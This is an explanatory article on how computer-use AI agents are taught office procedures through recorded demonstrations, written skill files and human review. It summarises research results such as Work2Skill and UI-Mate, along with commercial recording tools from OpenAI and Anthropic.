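# Teaching and supervising AI agents at work: demonstrations, visual feedback and human checking

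## Why a capable agent still has to be taught a job

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using software tools. A computer-use agent works through the screen, mouse and keyboard as a person does, so in principle it can operate any program an office worker can, including old ones that can't be controlled any other way. Companies now give these agents ordinary office work, such as filling in forms, moving figures between spreadsheets and answering service requests. The agents start with broad ability but no knowledge of the particular workplace, so somebody has to teach them how it does things and check the results.

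*Work2Skill* (2026), a paper on turning recordings of people's work into instructions for agents, gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to "submit my reimbursement." The request leaves out which internal portal to use, which receipts to attach and what to check before submitting. The agent has general abilities from its training, such as reading a receipt, adding up the amounts and finding an upload button. It does not know local procedures, such as the portal's address and the spending limit for hotels, which are probably written down in a handbook it has never seen. Other conventions are not in any handbook. Perhaps the finance team sends back any claim that covers two trips, or everyone books client dinners under the project rather than under travel. Long-serving staff know these conventions so well that they would not think to mention them.

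*UI-Mate* (2026), a report by the Chinese company Tencent on its own computer-use agent, finds such conventions in file organisation, templates, naming and output formats. Spelling them all out can take as much effort as doing the task by hand, so people keep their requests short. The agent then fills the gaps itself, and may fill them differently each time. Suppose the reimbursement leaves three choices open and the agent has an 80% chance of getting each one right. It gets all three right in about half of its attempts (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), so the same request to the same agent can succeed on Monday and fail on Thursday. Average success rates don't show this inconsistency. An agent that always succeeds at half of its tasks gets the same score as one that succeeds half the time at every task, but only the first is much use to someone who wants to delegate.

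Jobs differ in how much they leave the agent to find out. In *Work Agents*, a survey of the field, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) call this the openness of the work, meaning how much of the relevant files, information, interfaces and rules is known before the work starts and how much comes to light only during it. An expense claim is fairly open work for an agent on its first day, even if it looks closed to the person who asks for it.

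### How a computer-use agent works

The agent receives an instruction in ordinary language and a screenshot. It produces some written reasoning and then an action, such as a click at a certain place or a line of typing. The software around the model carries out the action, takes a new screenshot and passes it back, and the cycle repeats until the agent declares the task finished or uses up its allowance of steps. In the notation of *UI-Mate*, one turn of the cycle is

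$$(r_t, a_t) \sim \pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid x, h_t, o_t).$$

Here x is the instruction, o_t is the current screenshot, and h_t is the history of recent turns. The model is π, and θ is its weights, the numbers that training has adjusted. Given everything to the right of the bar, the model assigns probabilities to possible responses and draws one, which consists of some reasoning r_t and an action a_t. A trajectory is the full sequence of what the agent saw and did in one attempt.

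The history in this formula is short because Tencent's agent keeps only a limited window of recent responses, which stops the input from growing with the length of the task. On a long job, the agent can therefore lose track of something it read many screens earlier. The trajectory also doesn't show whether the work is right, so research settings use an automatic evaluator, a program that checks the final state of the computer. Few offices have a program that can recognise a correct expense claim, so a person usually has to check it.

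Using the agent changes x, h_t and o_t but not θ, because a model's weights are normally frozen, or kept fixed, once a developer puts it into service. An agent may spend an hour on Monday discovering that the portal rejects photographs above a certain size, find a way round the limit and submit the claim. On Tuesday it starts with the same weights and an empty history, and it runs into the same rejection. A human clerk would have needed that hour only once. Researchers disagree about how far this lack of on-the-job learning delays AI's economic effect. Developers can retrain a model, but that takes many examples and much engineering work, which is hard to justify for one company's expense rules.

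Keeping the lesson outside the model is cheaper than changing its weights. Xu and colleagues divide an agent into the model and its harness, the surrounding software that assembles what the model sees, runs its tools and recovers from errors. The harness can hold a memory, where lessons are stored and looked up later, and skills, which are reusable written procedures added to the agent's instructions when it does a task. Both improve what the model reads, which is the part of the formula to the right of the bar, and leave the weights unchanged. A lesson stored this way helps only if the harness finds it at the right moment and the model then follows it.

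### Where the lessons come from

One source an agent can learn from is a demonstration, a record of a person or another agent doing the task. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer tools that make such recordings. For the reimbursement, an employee would submit one claim in the usual way while the software recorded the screen. The recording would capture which portal the employee used and the order of the steps, including habits the employee would never have thought to write down.

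An agent can also learn from the screen. After each action, the new screenshot shows whether the portal accepted the date or whether a table has run off the edge of the page, so the agent can correct itself at once without taking up anyone's time. But it learns only what the software displays, and a portal will usually accept a dinner booked under the wrong budget without showing an error.

For such errors, the agent depends on feedback about finished work. A verdict shows only whether the result was right, while a correction also shows what the agent should have done.

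Human checking enters mainly at this last point, where it catches errors and can teach the agent. Suppose a reviewer in the finance department notices that the agent has filed a dinner under travel and sends the claim back. This keeps a wrong entry out of the company's books, and if someone stores the reason, the agent can apply it to the next claim. If the reviewer approves the claim instead, the wrong entry stands, and a memory that treats approval as proof of success will keep the faulty procedure for reuse. Xu and colleagues allow for programs, people or other models as judges, and for checks during the work as well as after it, with the results feeding into later decisions. The agent's lessons will be no better than the judgements, whoever makes them. Demonstrations also depend on judgement, because somebody has to decide that the recording shows the task done properly.

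### From recorded macros to language models

The idea of teaching a computer by showing it what to do is about fifty years old. David Canfield Smith's Pygmalion, a Stanford doctoral project of 1975, let a user build a program by working through an example on the screen. Researchers came to call this programming by demonstration, and in 1993 Allen Cypher collected the early systems in a book, *Watch What I Do*. Cypher's own system, Eager, ran inside Apple's HyperCard and detected when a user was repeating a pattern, highlighted the action it predicted next, and offered to finish the job. Recording the actions was easier than working out what the user intended. A user who clicks on the third message in a list may want the third message, the newest unread one, or the one from the accounts department, and a single example doesn't show which. Simple macro recorders replayed the exact clicks, so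 they broke when a window moved. More sophisticated systems used hand-written rules to guess the intent, but these seldom worked outside the program they were designed for.

Imitation learning doesn't need hand-written rules. A model trains on pairs of situations and recorded human actions until it produces the action that the person would have taken. Around 1990, Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN, at Carnegie Mellon University, learned this way to steer a van from camera images. But errors compound. A model that copies well in familiar situations makes one mistake, lands in a situation that no recording contains, and makes another. If it errs with probability ε at each step of a task of T steps, and one error can spoil every step that follows, the expected number of spoiled steps can reach εT(T+1)/2. With a 1% error rate and 50 steps, that is up to about 13 spoiled steps, compared with half a step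 if each error stayed isolated. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed this quadratic growth in 2010. A year later, with Geoffrey Gordon, they proposed a remedy called DAgger, in which the learner acts and an expert then labels the situations it reached with the right action. This is, in effect, teaching by correction. Imitation learning still needed a great many examples. When Peter Humphreys and colleagues at DeepMind trained a model to do short web tasks in 2022, they used about 2.4 million human demonstrations as well as reinforcement learning.

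No company has 2.4 million recordings of its reimbursement procedure. Language models made this less of an obstacle because they can take up a new task from their input alone. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) showed that OpenAI's GPT-3 could do many tasks from a description and a handful of examples, with no change to its weights. Later models also accept images, so the input can include a screen. A single demonstration, written out as steps, can now be enough to help, since the model can already recognize receipts and drop-down menus and has only this company's choices left to learn. The third message is still ambiguous, but a general model guesses the intention better than a hand-written rule did, and a person can clarify it in a sentence.

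### How much agents can do already

The best-known measure of general ability comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It starts by paying skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and timing them. It then has each AI agent attempt the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time the task took people. In its simplest form the curve is

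$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where t is the human time for the task and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is exactly one half, and h is the model's 50% time horizon. In early 2026 METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, up from about five for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released two and a half months before it, as Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported. METR's original plot had shown the horizon doubling every four months. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added tasks that take people far longer, and found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

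The hours in these time horizons are hours of human work, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success on any one task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer can't use the horizon to predict which of these groups a given job will fall into.

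The trend in time horizons is more certain than the exact hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed doubling times by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Long tasks are scarce, which adds to the noise. Cotra pointed out that the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even the low end of that interval is more than double GPT-5's horizon. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) calculated that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

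The kind of task in the test matters most for teaching. METR makes its tasks self-contained and well specified so that the comparison is fair to people and agents, which deliberately removes local procedures and unwritten conventions. It advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for a new hire or freelance contractor with little or no background in the project. A 12-hour horizon is therefore evidence of what an agent can do with complete instructions. An agent with that horizon can still send a reimbursement request to the wrong portal if its instructions don't say which one to use, even though an experienced employee could submit the request in a few minutes.

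AI models score lower on tests that leave in the context of real work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes how the research institute Epoch AI tried six models on 11 tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The models had to gather context themselves, and Epoch held them to the standard it expects of its staff. The two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when Epoch tested those two newer models and four others, none reached the employee standard. Eleven tasks from one institute is a small sample, and the averages don't separate the effect of missing context from that of lacking skill.

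Some of the shortfall is probably due to a lack of skill, or at least of judgement. For its November update, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Showing a model how one company does a task, such as filing expenses, would not fix that.

The size of the gap is in dispute. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons on METR's scale with figures OpenAI and Google have published about work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, Naam found the METR-style horizons 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. Those multiples are rough, because Naam inferred the METR-style horizons from a different capability index, and some of the companies' real tasks may have been impossible for anyone. The direction of the gap is more believable than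 its size, because METR itself has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and score substantially lower when graders judge the work as a whole instead of running an automatic test.

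## Recording a person's work and turning it into written instructions

One way to use a recorded demonstration is to have a model write it up as a skill. The most thorough test of this so far is *Work2Skill*, which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and other institutions published in October 2026. They built a recorder called WorkRecorder, used it to collect 350 successful demonstrations (WorkDemo-350), had AI models write skills from them, and measured how much the skills helped.

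In one demonstration, a person books a restaurant on TableFind, a site in MyPCBench, which is a test made up of personal office work and everyday errands. The task is to reserve a table for ten at Cotogna next Friday for an after-party. The person must also look up three other restaurants around Scranton in case Cotogna is full, mark the top two as favourites, and then confirm Cotogna with a note about the party. The video lasts 156 seconds and contains 37 actions.

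### Why coordinates are not enough

The first action in the log is a left click, 3.9 seconds into the video. A basic recorder would store the click's time and pixel coordinates. The coordinates identify a spot on the screen but not what was there, so simple macro recorders broke when a window moved. An agent with only the coordinates can't look for the right button elsewhere because it has no description of the button.

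WorkRecorder gets the description from accessibility data. Many programs give the operating system the name, role and position of each on-screen control so that screen readers can read them aloud to blind users. When the person clicks, the recorder looks up which controls lie under the pointer. There are usually several, such as a button inside a panel inside a window, so it prefers named controls that a person can operate, and smaller controls over larger ones. The first action in the restaurant log therefore reads "Left Click push button - Calendar". Menu items vanish once someone selects them, so the recorder also searches the interface events from around the same moment. The matching is a best guess, and clicks in programs that supply no accessibility data have no names.

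A system can also work from pictures alone. *ShowUI-Aloha* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), from the National University of Singapore, draws a translucent red X on the screenshot where the user clicked. It then gives a model the whole screen and a close-up, and asks for a description. In one example, the log has a click at (886, 1068), which the model describes as "Click the search bar in the taskbar." The model also writes down what it sees, what the user probably intends and what should happen next. The program on the screen doesn't have to supply any information about its interface, but the model has to recognise every icon by sight.

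Whichever method it uses to identify the control, the recorder has to pair each action with the right image. If a click on a search button is paired with a screenshot from a second later, it looks like a click on one of the search results. WorkRecorder's video, mouse and keyboard events, and accessibility data can come from two computers, because the person sits at a Mac and may be operating a remote Linux desktop. The recorder places all of them on the video's timeline, which begins at the first frame, and does not start if the two computers' clocks differ by more than two seconds. It saves still images around clicks, shortcuts and the ends of drags and scrolls. After an action, it can wait for the page to stop changing so that the image shows the result.

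### From the recording to a skill

*Work2Skill* gives the finished recording to an agent whose only job is to write the skill. The agent has tools to list the files, read the action log, open images and sample any stretch of the video. This avoids loading the whole recording at once, which would crowd the model's input, or choosing a fixed set of frames beforehand, which might leave out the one that matters. The agent must read the task first and look at images from the beginning, the critical points and the end. After that it decides what to inspect, and it can go back to the recording when a draft has a gap. For the restaurant booking, GPT-5.5 made 30 tool calls, opened 22 images and sampled the video twice. It wrote a draft, read it back, revised it and read it again.

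A written policy governs what goes into the skill. The agent should keep the rules for choosing between options, any formulas and quantities, the order of steps that depend on each other, values that carry over between steps, and visible checks that a step has worked. It should drop coordinates, timestamps and stray clicks, and replace details specific to the demonstration, such as dates and names, with references to whatever the new task specifies. Under the policy, a demonstrated change is not permission to repeat it. If the person happened to cancel an old booking, the agent following the skill shouldn't look for a booking to cancel.

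Xing, Lin and Lieberman (2026), in *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?*, compared ways of writing up the same actions. In one example, making a slide title bold and setting it to 36 points takes seven actions. The flat version is a numbered list of these actions, including pressing Ctrl+B and typing "36". The structured version groups them under three subgoals (select the title, make it bold and set its size), each with one condition that must hold before it and one that must hold after. It also replaces the 36 with a blank for the font size. They found that the structured version works better than the flat list. An agent that has read "title text fully selected" as a condition can notice that nothing is selected before it presses Ctrl+B, and the blank lets it use the procedure for other sizes.

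The skill is an ordinary text file, called SKILL.md in the convention that *Work2Skill* follows, with a name and a short description at the top and the procedure below. According to Anthropic's *How to create custom skills*, the file is laid out this way because the company's model, Claude, sees the names and descriptions of all the user's skills but opens a skill's full text only when its description fits the task. The description can be at most 200 characters long, and if it is vague, Claude may never open the file. The experiments in *Work2Skill* did not test for this problem, because the researchers placed the right skill in the agent's instructions for every task.

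They also never ran a skill before using it. A program checks that the file has a name, a description and some text, and that the writing agent has read the final version back. It does not check whether the procedure works, and the writing agent never learns how its skills performed. If the agent misreads the recording, the mistake is discovered only when another agent follows the skill, if at all.

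### What the booking skill preserved

The researchers had GPT-5.5 make the restaurant booking with three sets of instructions, all derived from the same demonstration. The first set was the skill, the second came from ShowUI-Aloha, and the third came from Demo2Tutorial, which turns recordings into illustrated software tutorials. An evaluator then checked eight requirements.

All three attempts set the date and party size, reserved Cotogna with the note, obtained a confirmation number and checked the final details. With instructions from ShowUI-Aloha or Demo2Tutorial, the agent failed the other four requirements, which were to open three alternative restaurants, view each one's page, save the top two, and check after a refresh that everything was still there. Those two attempts scored 55 out of 100, and the attempt with the skill scored 100. All three would have looked successful to someone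 who only glanced at the confirmation screen.

The skill contains these instructions for the parts that are easy to get wrong:

| What can go wrong | Instruction in the skill |
|---|---|
| The search page goes back to its default date and party size | Check both again before relying on the list of fallbacks |
| Cotogna appears among its own fallbacks | Count only restaurants other than the first choice |
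| "Top two" is open to interpretation | Take the first two that qualify in the current ranking |
| The heart button removes a favourite as well as adding one | Leave a heart alone if it is already filled |
| The agent confirms Cotogna and stops | Keep the final confirmation until the fallbacks are done |
| The confirmation hides a mistake or an omission | Open the list of reservations, and check the favourites too |

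A log of clicks would show few of these. A successful demonstration probably doesn't show anyone removing a favourite by accident, so the model must have supplied that warning from its general knowledge of such buttons. The skill is not fully general, because it still looks for fallbacks around Scranton. The researchers chose this case to illustrate their method, and its gain of 45 points is far above the average.

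### How much the skills helped

The 350 demonstrations, about eight and a half hours of video in total, cover 64 tasks from MyPCBench and 286 from OSWorld-Verified, a well-known test of general desktop and web tasks. The researchers discarded recordings that left out key steps or ended in the wrong state, so every skill started from a correct example. They tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and two smaller open-weight models from the Qwen family. Each model wrote its own skills, then attempted the demonstrated tasks with a limit of 100 steps per task. The table shows the percentage of tasks for which each model earned full credit.

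| Test and model | No skill | ShowUI-Aloha | Demo2Tutorial | *Work2Skill* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MyPCBench: GPT-5.5 | 23.44 | 37.50 | 37.50 | 48.44 |
| MyPCBench: Opus 4.8 | 42.19 | 34.38 | 42.19 | 50.00 |
| MyPCBench: Qwen3.5-35B | 9.38 | 12.50 | 9.38 | 20.31 |
| MyPCBench: Qwen3.5-9B | 6.25 | 3.13 | 6.25 | 12.50 |
| OSWorld: GPT-5.5 | 70.98 | 69.93 | 76.22 | 78.67 |
| OSWorld: Opus 4.8 | 77.97 | 76.57 | 78.67 | 79.37 |
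| OSWorld: Qwen3.5-35B | 32.17 | 30.42 | 32.52 | 36.01 |
| OSWorld: Qwen3.5-9B | 26.92 | 24.13 | 25.52 | 32.52 |

With the skills, GPT-5.5 fully completed 31 MyPCBench tasks, up from 15. Opus 4.8 went from 27 to 32, which is weaker evidence than the percentages suggest. Even if the skills turned five failures into successes and caused no new failures, chance alone would produce a split that lopsided about one time in 16. The improvement across all eight rows is more convincing than most of the individual rows. Gains on OSWorld are smaller, perhaps because its tasks depend less on one user's circumstances and the two stronger models could already do most of them.

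The tests also award partial credit, which helps explain the jump for GPT-5.5. Without a skill, it averaged 74.73 points out of 100 on MyPCBench but fully completed fewer than a quarter of the tasks. It was evidently doing most of each task and missing a requirement or two, much as in the restaurant booking. Skills raised its average by about 10.5 points and doubled the number of tasks it fully completed. The increase in completed tasks will matter more to someone who has to finish or redo the incomplete ones.

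Instructions from the rival methods sometimes made models perform worse. ShowUI-Aloha's instructions lowered the average score of all four models on OSWorld and cut Opus 4.8's full completions on MyPCBench from 27 to 22. A capable model has its own way of doing a task, and a list of someone else's actions can pull it away from that without explaining why those actions made sense. The comparison puts the rivals at a disadvantage, because the researchers needed to pass all the guidance through the same text-only channel. They kept only the action sentences from ShowUI-Aloha and removed the pictures from Demo2Tutorial. The original ShowUI-Aloha, by Zhang and colleagues, has its own planner that tracks the task while reading the demonstration.

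On MyPCBench, GPT-5.5 used about 335,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) to write each skill, roughly twice as many as with either rival method. It also took more steps to do the tasks with a skill than without one, averaging 47 instead of 41, although the other three models took fewer steps with a skill.

### Changed tasks, other models and missing evidence

In these results, each agent repeated the task its skill came from, but a workplace rarely needs exactly the same thing twice. *Work2Skill* therefore rewrote all 64 MyPCBench tasks, keeping the application but changing what the user wanted. A flight to New York on Friday evening with a seat on the left became a flight to Philadelphia on Tuesday morning with a seat on the right. Another task changed from picking the three largest positions in a betting market to picking the two smallest. The agents received the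 original skills unchanged.

GPT-5.5 fully completed 46.88% of the changed tasks with the skills and 37.50% without. Opus 4.8 fully completed 54.69% with them and 45.31% without. Both Qwen models also improved, though the smaller one did no better than with Demo2Tutorial's text. GPT-5.5 gained much less than on the original tasks, mostly because its success rate without help was higher on the changed tasks, while its rate with the skills was almost the same. The skills therefore seem to hold procedures and not just the answers to particular tasks. The test doesn't cover a redesigned application or a different one with the same purpose.

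A company may also want to keep its skills when it changes models. The researchers exchanged skills between GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest of the four models. GPT-5.5 fully completed 39.06% of the original MyPCBench tasks with the small model's skills, compared with 23.44% without skills and 48.44% with its own. The small model struggled to carry out instructions and gained little from GPT-5.5's skills, completing 14.06% of the tasks with them and 12.50% with its own, a difference of one task.

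To find out which parts of a recording matter, the team removed them in turn and had GPT-5.5 write all the skills again each time. Removing the still images had the largest effect on the average score, which fell by 10.63 points to about the level of having no skill. The agent could still sample the video, so having the right frame already linked to each action seems to matter a great deal. Removing the input log had the largest effect on full completions, which dropped from 31 tasks to 17. That drop is harder to interpret because the researchers also removed the captions and click marks that WorkRecorder draws on the images. Removing the names of the controls also made the skills worse. A list of actions with named controls but no pictures produced better skills than the raw video, but worse ones than the full recording.

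In a final comparison, the writing agent had to follow a fixed order of work, with images first, then video, then writing. The average score fell by about four points, and GPT-5.5 fully completed four fewer tasks. The writing agent used 12.7% more tokens when it chose the order itself.

### Adding what an expert knows

Any practised computer user could do most of the tasks in MyPCBench and OSWorld. For *OmegaUse-SOP*, Xiao, An and colleagues (2026) recorded experts doing specialised work in PVsyst, a program that simulates the output of solar power plants. The team came from Baidu and a Chinese power-engineering company, and chose five tasks from the company's real workflow, such as importing weather data and setting the electrical losses of a planned plant.

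Given only the request, GPT-5.5 completed three of the five tasks, Opus 4.7 completed two and a Qwen model completed one. With the recorded procedure, each model completed all five. The team also gave the Qwen model the raw log of clicks and keystrokes, without having a model work out what each click was aimed at. Qwen then completed only two tasks, one more than with no demonstration. The test was very small, but the result agrees with other evidence that agents learn little from click coordinates.

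A task counted as completed if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts. An agent that succeeds half the time would pass a task on that measure 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³). An agent could therefore complete five out of five tasks and still fail fairly often on single attempts, which matters to anyone who wants to run the procedure once and use the result.

Besides the recording, the agents also had rules that experts added when they saw mistakes in the trials. When an agent had to change the number of solar modules in a row, it sometimes clicked the wrong one of two small arrows, so an expert added a rule that the upper arrow increases the value and the lower one decreases it. Sometimes an agent kept the tilt angle from the demonstration although the user had asked for another, so an expert added a rule that the user's values come first. The skill-writing policy in *Work2Skill*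 tries to prevent this second kind of mistake, in which a detail of one occasion is treated as part of the procedure. Here the mistake appeared only when somebody ran the procedure. Xiao and colleagues expect users to run and correct a procedure several times. Their result shows what a recording can achieve together with an expert who has time to watch and correct, and is weaker evidence of what a recording can achieve by itself.

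### The tools that companies sell

OpenAI's Record & Replay is part of Codex, the company's app for coding and computer work. Business customers got it on 18 June 2026, according to the release notes *ChatGPT Business* (2026). The user starts a recording, does the task and stops the recording. According to OpenAI's guide *Record & Replay*, Codex observes the actions and window content it needs to learn the workflow. It then drafts a skill that covers when to use the procedure, what inputs it needs, what steps to follow and how to check the result. The user can read and edit the draft or ask Codex to refine it. For the next expense claim, the user starts a new conversation, asks for the skill and supplies the new receipts. Codex doesn't have to repeat the recorded clicks, and can use a browser or a connected service if one is available.

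Anthropic's equivalent, "Record a skill", came out in July, according to Android Authority's *Forget prompts* (2026). It records the screen, clicks, typing and the user's voice. Anthropic recommends talking through the task, because narration can explain things the screen doesn't show, such as why someone skips a step or how they choose between two options. The experiments in *Work2Skill* didn't use speech, so they didn't measure how much narration helps, but narration does address the most obvious weakness of a silent recording. A session can last about ten minutes. Claude then proposes a new skill, or changes to an existing one if the recording overlaps with it. The user can read the text before saving or dismissing it, and can edit saved skills later.

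Both tools run only on Macs. OpenAI's was at first unavailable in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. Anthropic offers recording on its Pro, Max and Team plans, but not on its free plan or its Enterprise plan for large organisations. Both companies warn users to keep secrets off the screen. The risk of recording secrets is one of several privacy concerns that affect whether workplaces adopt such tools.

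OpenAI advises users to supply what the software can't work out alone. Before recording, they should state the goal and name the inputs that will vary. Afterwards, they should add preferences that the recording didn't reveal, such as naming conventions, default values and decision points. For example, an employee whose finance team rejects claims covering two trips would have to mention that rule, because a recording of one acceptable claim wouldn't show it. Neither company's guide includes figures for how often the resulting skills work.

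### Learning from ordinary work

All of these methods need somebody to decide that a task is worth recording and then perform it cleanly from start to finish. Alternatively, software can observe people's normal work and pick out the procedures. This takes no effort from the user, but the software has to find where one task ends and the next begins, and nobody has confirmed that the recorded work is a good example to follow.

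Software that turns a recording into instructions first has to recognise what the person is doing. In *The Invisible Mentor*, Yan, Head and colleagues (2025) tested this on Excel recordings, without input logs or accessibility data. Their program, InvisibleMentor, advises the person rather than teaching an agent. In one session, somebody used Find and Replace to change W to Woman in a column, then used it again to repair entries that now read "Womenomen", and the program suggested a formula instead. InvisibleMentor takes one frame of video every five seconds and uses GPT-4.1 to reconstruct the actions. At one frame per second, the model kept reporting the same action several times and needed 41 minutes to process an hour of video. At one frame every ten seconds, it missed brief events such as pop-up messages.

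On 25 recordings of people doing 14 simple spreadsheet tasks, the reconstruction scored about 90% on F1, a measure that counts both missed and invented actions. The model, GPT-4.1, caught most insertions and deletions, which usually change the screen visibly, but it missed 58.3% of the times someone made a cell bold and 35.7% of changes to the font colour. A house style consists largely of such choices, so an agent that learns from sampled video would pick up the sums in a report more reliably than its formatting. GPT-4.1 is now old, and a newer model would read the frames better, but it still couldn't see an action that fell between two frames. A keyboard log would capture those actions when they were done with a shortcut such as Ctrl+B.

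Twenty people then did a longer Excel task and compared InvisibleMentor's suggestions with those of Microsoft's Excel Copilot. They rated InvisibleMentor's as more useful and easier to follow, and said getting them took less effort. With Copilot they had to type out what they had been doing, so much of the advantage came from the recording. Yan and colleagues collected opinions straight after the task and did not measure whether anybody worked better later.

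*cotomi Act* (Oyamada, Takeoka and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser assistant of the same name, from the Japanese company NEC, that learns from its user's work. The software logs the user's actions on websites and changes of tab, and takes occasional screenshots. A language model divides the log into episodes, summarises each one, and turns the summaries into a timeline, a task board and a set of wiki pages about procedures and conventions. The user can correct any of these, and the agent searches them when an instruction is unclear. A wiki page can draw on weeks of browsing, whereas a skill made from a recording comes from one person on one occasion.

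NEC tested whether such pages help on WorkArena, a set of routine tasks in business software. The agent succeeded on about 51% of tasks without them, and its success rate rose by up to ten percentage points when it had pages for all six task categories. The largest improvement was in ordering items from a company catalogue, where the success rate rose from 75% to 99% after the agent received 48 short scripts. The script for ordering a laptop starts with opening the hardware category and ends with copying the request number from the confirmation page.

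The same experiment gives mixed support for written procedures. NEC stored the knowledge as complete records of past attempts, as scripts and as short general insights. Complete records lowered success by two points when they covered only one category, but gave the best results when they covered all six. Scripts and insights gave more consistent results. Oyamada and colleagues prefer these shorter forms because complete records become unwieldy at scale. But if the raw record holds details that every summary loses, that is a reason to keep it and let the agent refer back to it. Tencent's UI-Mate, for example, follows a demonstration on the live screen.

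For this test, the researchers ran an agent on the tasks, kept its successful attempts and treated them as if a human user had produced them. The test shows that good scripts help an agent that can find them. It can't show whether the software would extract a clean script from real browsing, which includes interruptions, abandoned attempts and long searches for the right form.

A simpler form of passive recording is already on sale. In August 2026 OpenAI released Computer History for Mac users on the Pro, Business and Enterprise plans. It records what users do across websites and apps and turns it into memories and a timeline for ChatGPT, according to Android Authority's *ChatGPT can now keep tabs on what you're up to* (2026). A memory of what someone did last Tuesday can help them resume unfinished work, but it is not yet a procedure that an agent should copy. Oyamada and colleagues expect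 their software to leave out most one-off mistakes because it gives more weight to repeated behaviour. But if an employee booked client dinners under the wrong budget every week, the software would include the error, which would stay in the wiki until someone who knew the rule happened to read the page.

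## Following a demonstration on a live screen

A skill turns a demonstration into general instructions before the work starts. An agent can also keep the demonstration available while it works and, unlike plain replay, compare each recorded step with the current screen before acting.

### Why replayed clicks fail

A replay program repeats recorded clicks and keystrokes in order, whatever is on the screen, so a click can miss its target when a window has moved. The program also retypes the recorded values, so it would enter last month's hotel bill in a new expense claim. A click can also have the opposite effect if the starting state is different. For example, a click that ticked a box marked "billable" during the recording will untick it if the box is already ticked when the form opens.

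Companies have used this kind of automation for years, under the name robotic process automation. According to *UFO2* (2025), a paper on desktop agents, the commercial tools rely on surface features such as window titles and regions of the screen. A reordered row of buttons or a renamed menu can break a script without warning, so people have to keep repairing the scripts.

Replay works better when nothing has changed. Song, Mansur and colleagues (2025) tested four Android replay tools in *Can You Mimic Me?*, using 34 everyday scenarios, such as creating a post, that lasted about 20 seconds on average. In 17% of the pairings of tool and scenario, the tool failed to record the scenario or replay it reliably. ReplayKit handled all 34 scenarios, while another tool failed on 12. Most failed replays happened because a click did not register, which disrupted every action after it.

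### Dividing the demonstration into subtasks

Tencent's UI-Mate, released in August 2026, uses a demonstration as a guide rather than replaying it. One demonstration in *UI-Mate* takes 323 actions to make a character in a simple game fire bullets on a timer in Godot, a program for making games. The recording includes screenshots from before and after each action. For each action, a model that can read images describes the state of the screen, the action, its purpose and how to recognise its target. The software then groups the actions into seven subtasks.

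A demonstration d contains N subtasks. Subtask n has a goal ℓ_n, a completion criterion v_n, and an ordered list of action descriptions u_n. In one subtask of the Godot example, the goal is to make the character create a bullet whenever the timer goes off. The subtask is complete when the character's script contains the necessary code and a side panel shows the bullet file in the right field. The actions include clicking inside a certain function and adding a line of code. The descriptions specify what to look for but contain no coordinates, so the agent has to find each control on its own screen.

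Without a demonstration, the agent bases its reasoning r_t and action a_t on the instruction x, the recent history h_t and the current screenshot o_t. A demonstration adds a fourth input, g_t, so the model π, with weights θ, gives each possible response the probability

$$\pi_\theta(r_t, a_t \mid x, h_t, o_t, g_t).$$

Here g_t is the part of the demonstration that the agent sees at step t. A function Φ selects it as g_t = Φ(d, n_t), where the pointer n_t is the number of the current subtask. The agent sees the goals of all the subtasks as a checklist, each marked done, current or still to do. It sees the criterion and action descriptions only for the current subtask. When no useful demonstration exists, g_t is empty and the agent works from the instruction alone.

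The agent also has one extra action, SUBTASK_COMPLETE, which it should use once the screenshot meets the criterion. This action moves the pointer:

$$n_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \min(n_t + 1,\, N) & \text{if } a_t = \text{SUBTASK\_COMPLETE},\\ n_t & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This rule lets the agent take as many actions as the subtask needs. A pointer that counted actions would no longer match the agent's progress as soon as the agent had to close an unexpected pop-up. But the agent judges whether the screen meets the criterion, and the pointer never moves back. If the agent declares a subtask complete too early, it no longer sees the detailed steps for that subtask, although the goal stays on the checklist.

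### Why the screen overrides the recording

A demonstration was recorded on another occasion, so it may refer to a button that is now missing or omit a click that is now required. Tencent therefore gives the current screenshot "veto power" over the demonstration. When the two conflict, the agent should take the action that fits the screen.

Models have to learn to check the screen while following a demonstration. If every demonstration in training matches the task, a model can get the right answer by copying the next step without looking. *UI-Mate* describes two measures against such copying. In some training examples, the demonstration only partly matches the screen or is unrelated to it, though most demonstrations still match. Tencent also removes minor actions, such as scrolling and closing pop-ups, from the training demonstrations, but still requires the model to perform them. In real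 work, the trained agent gets the full list of actions, which Tencent found more effective.

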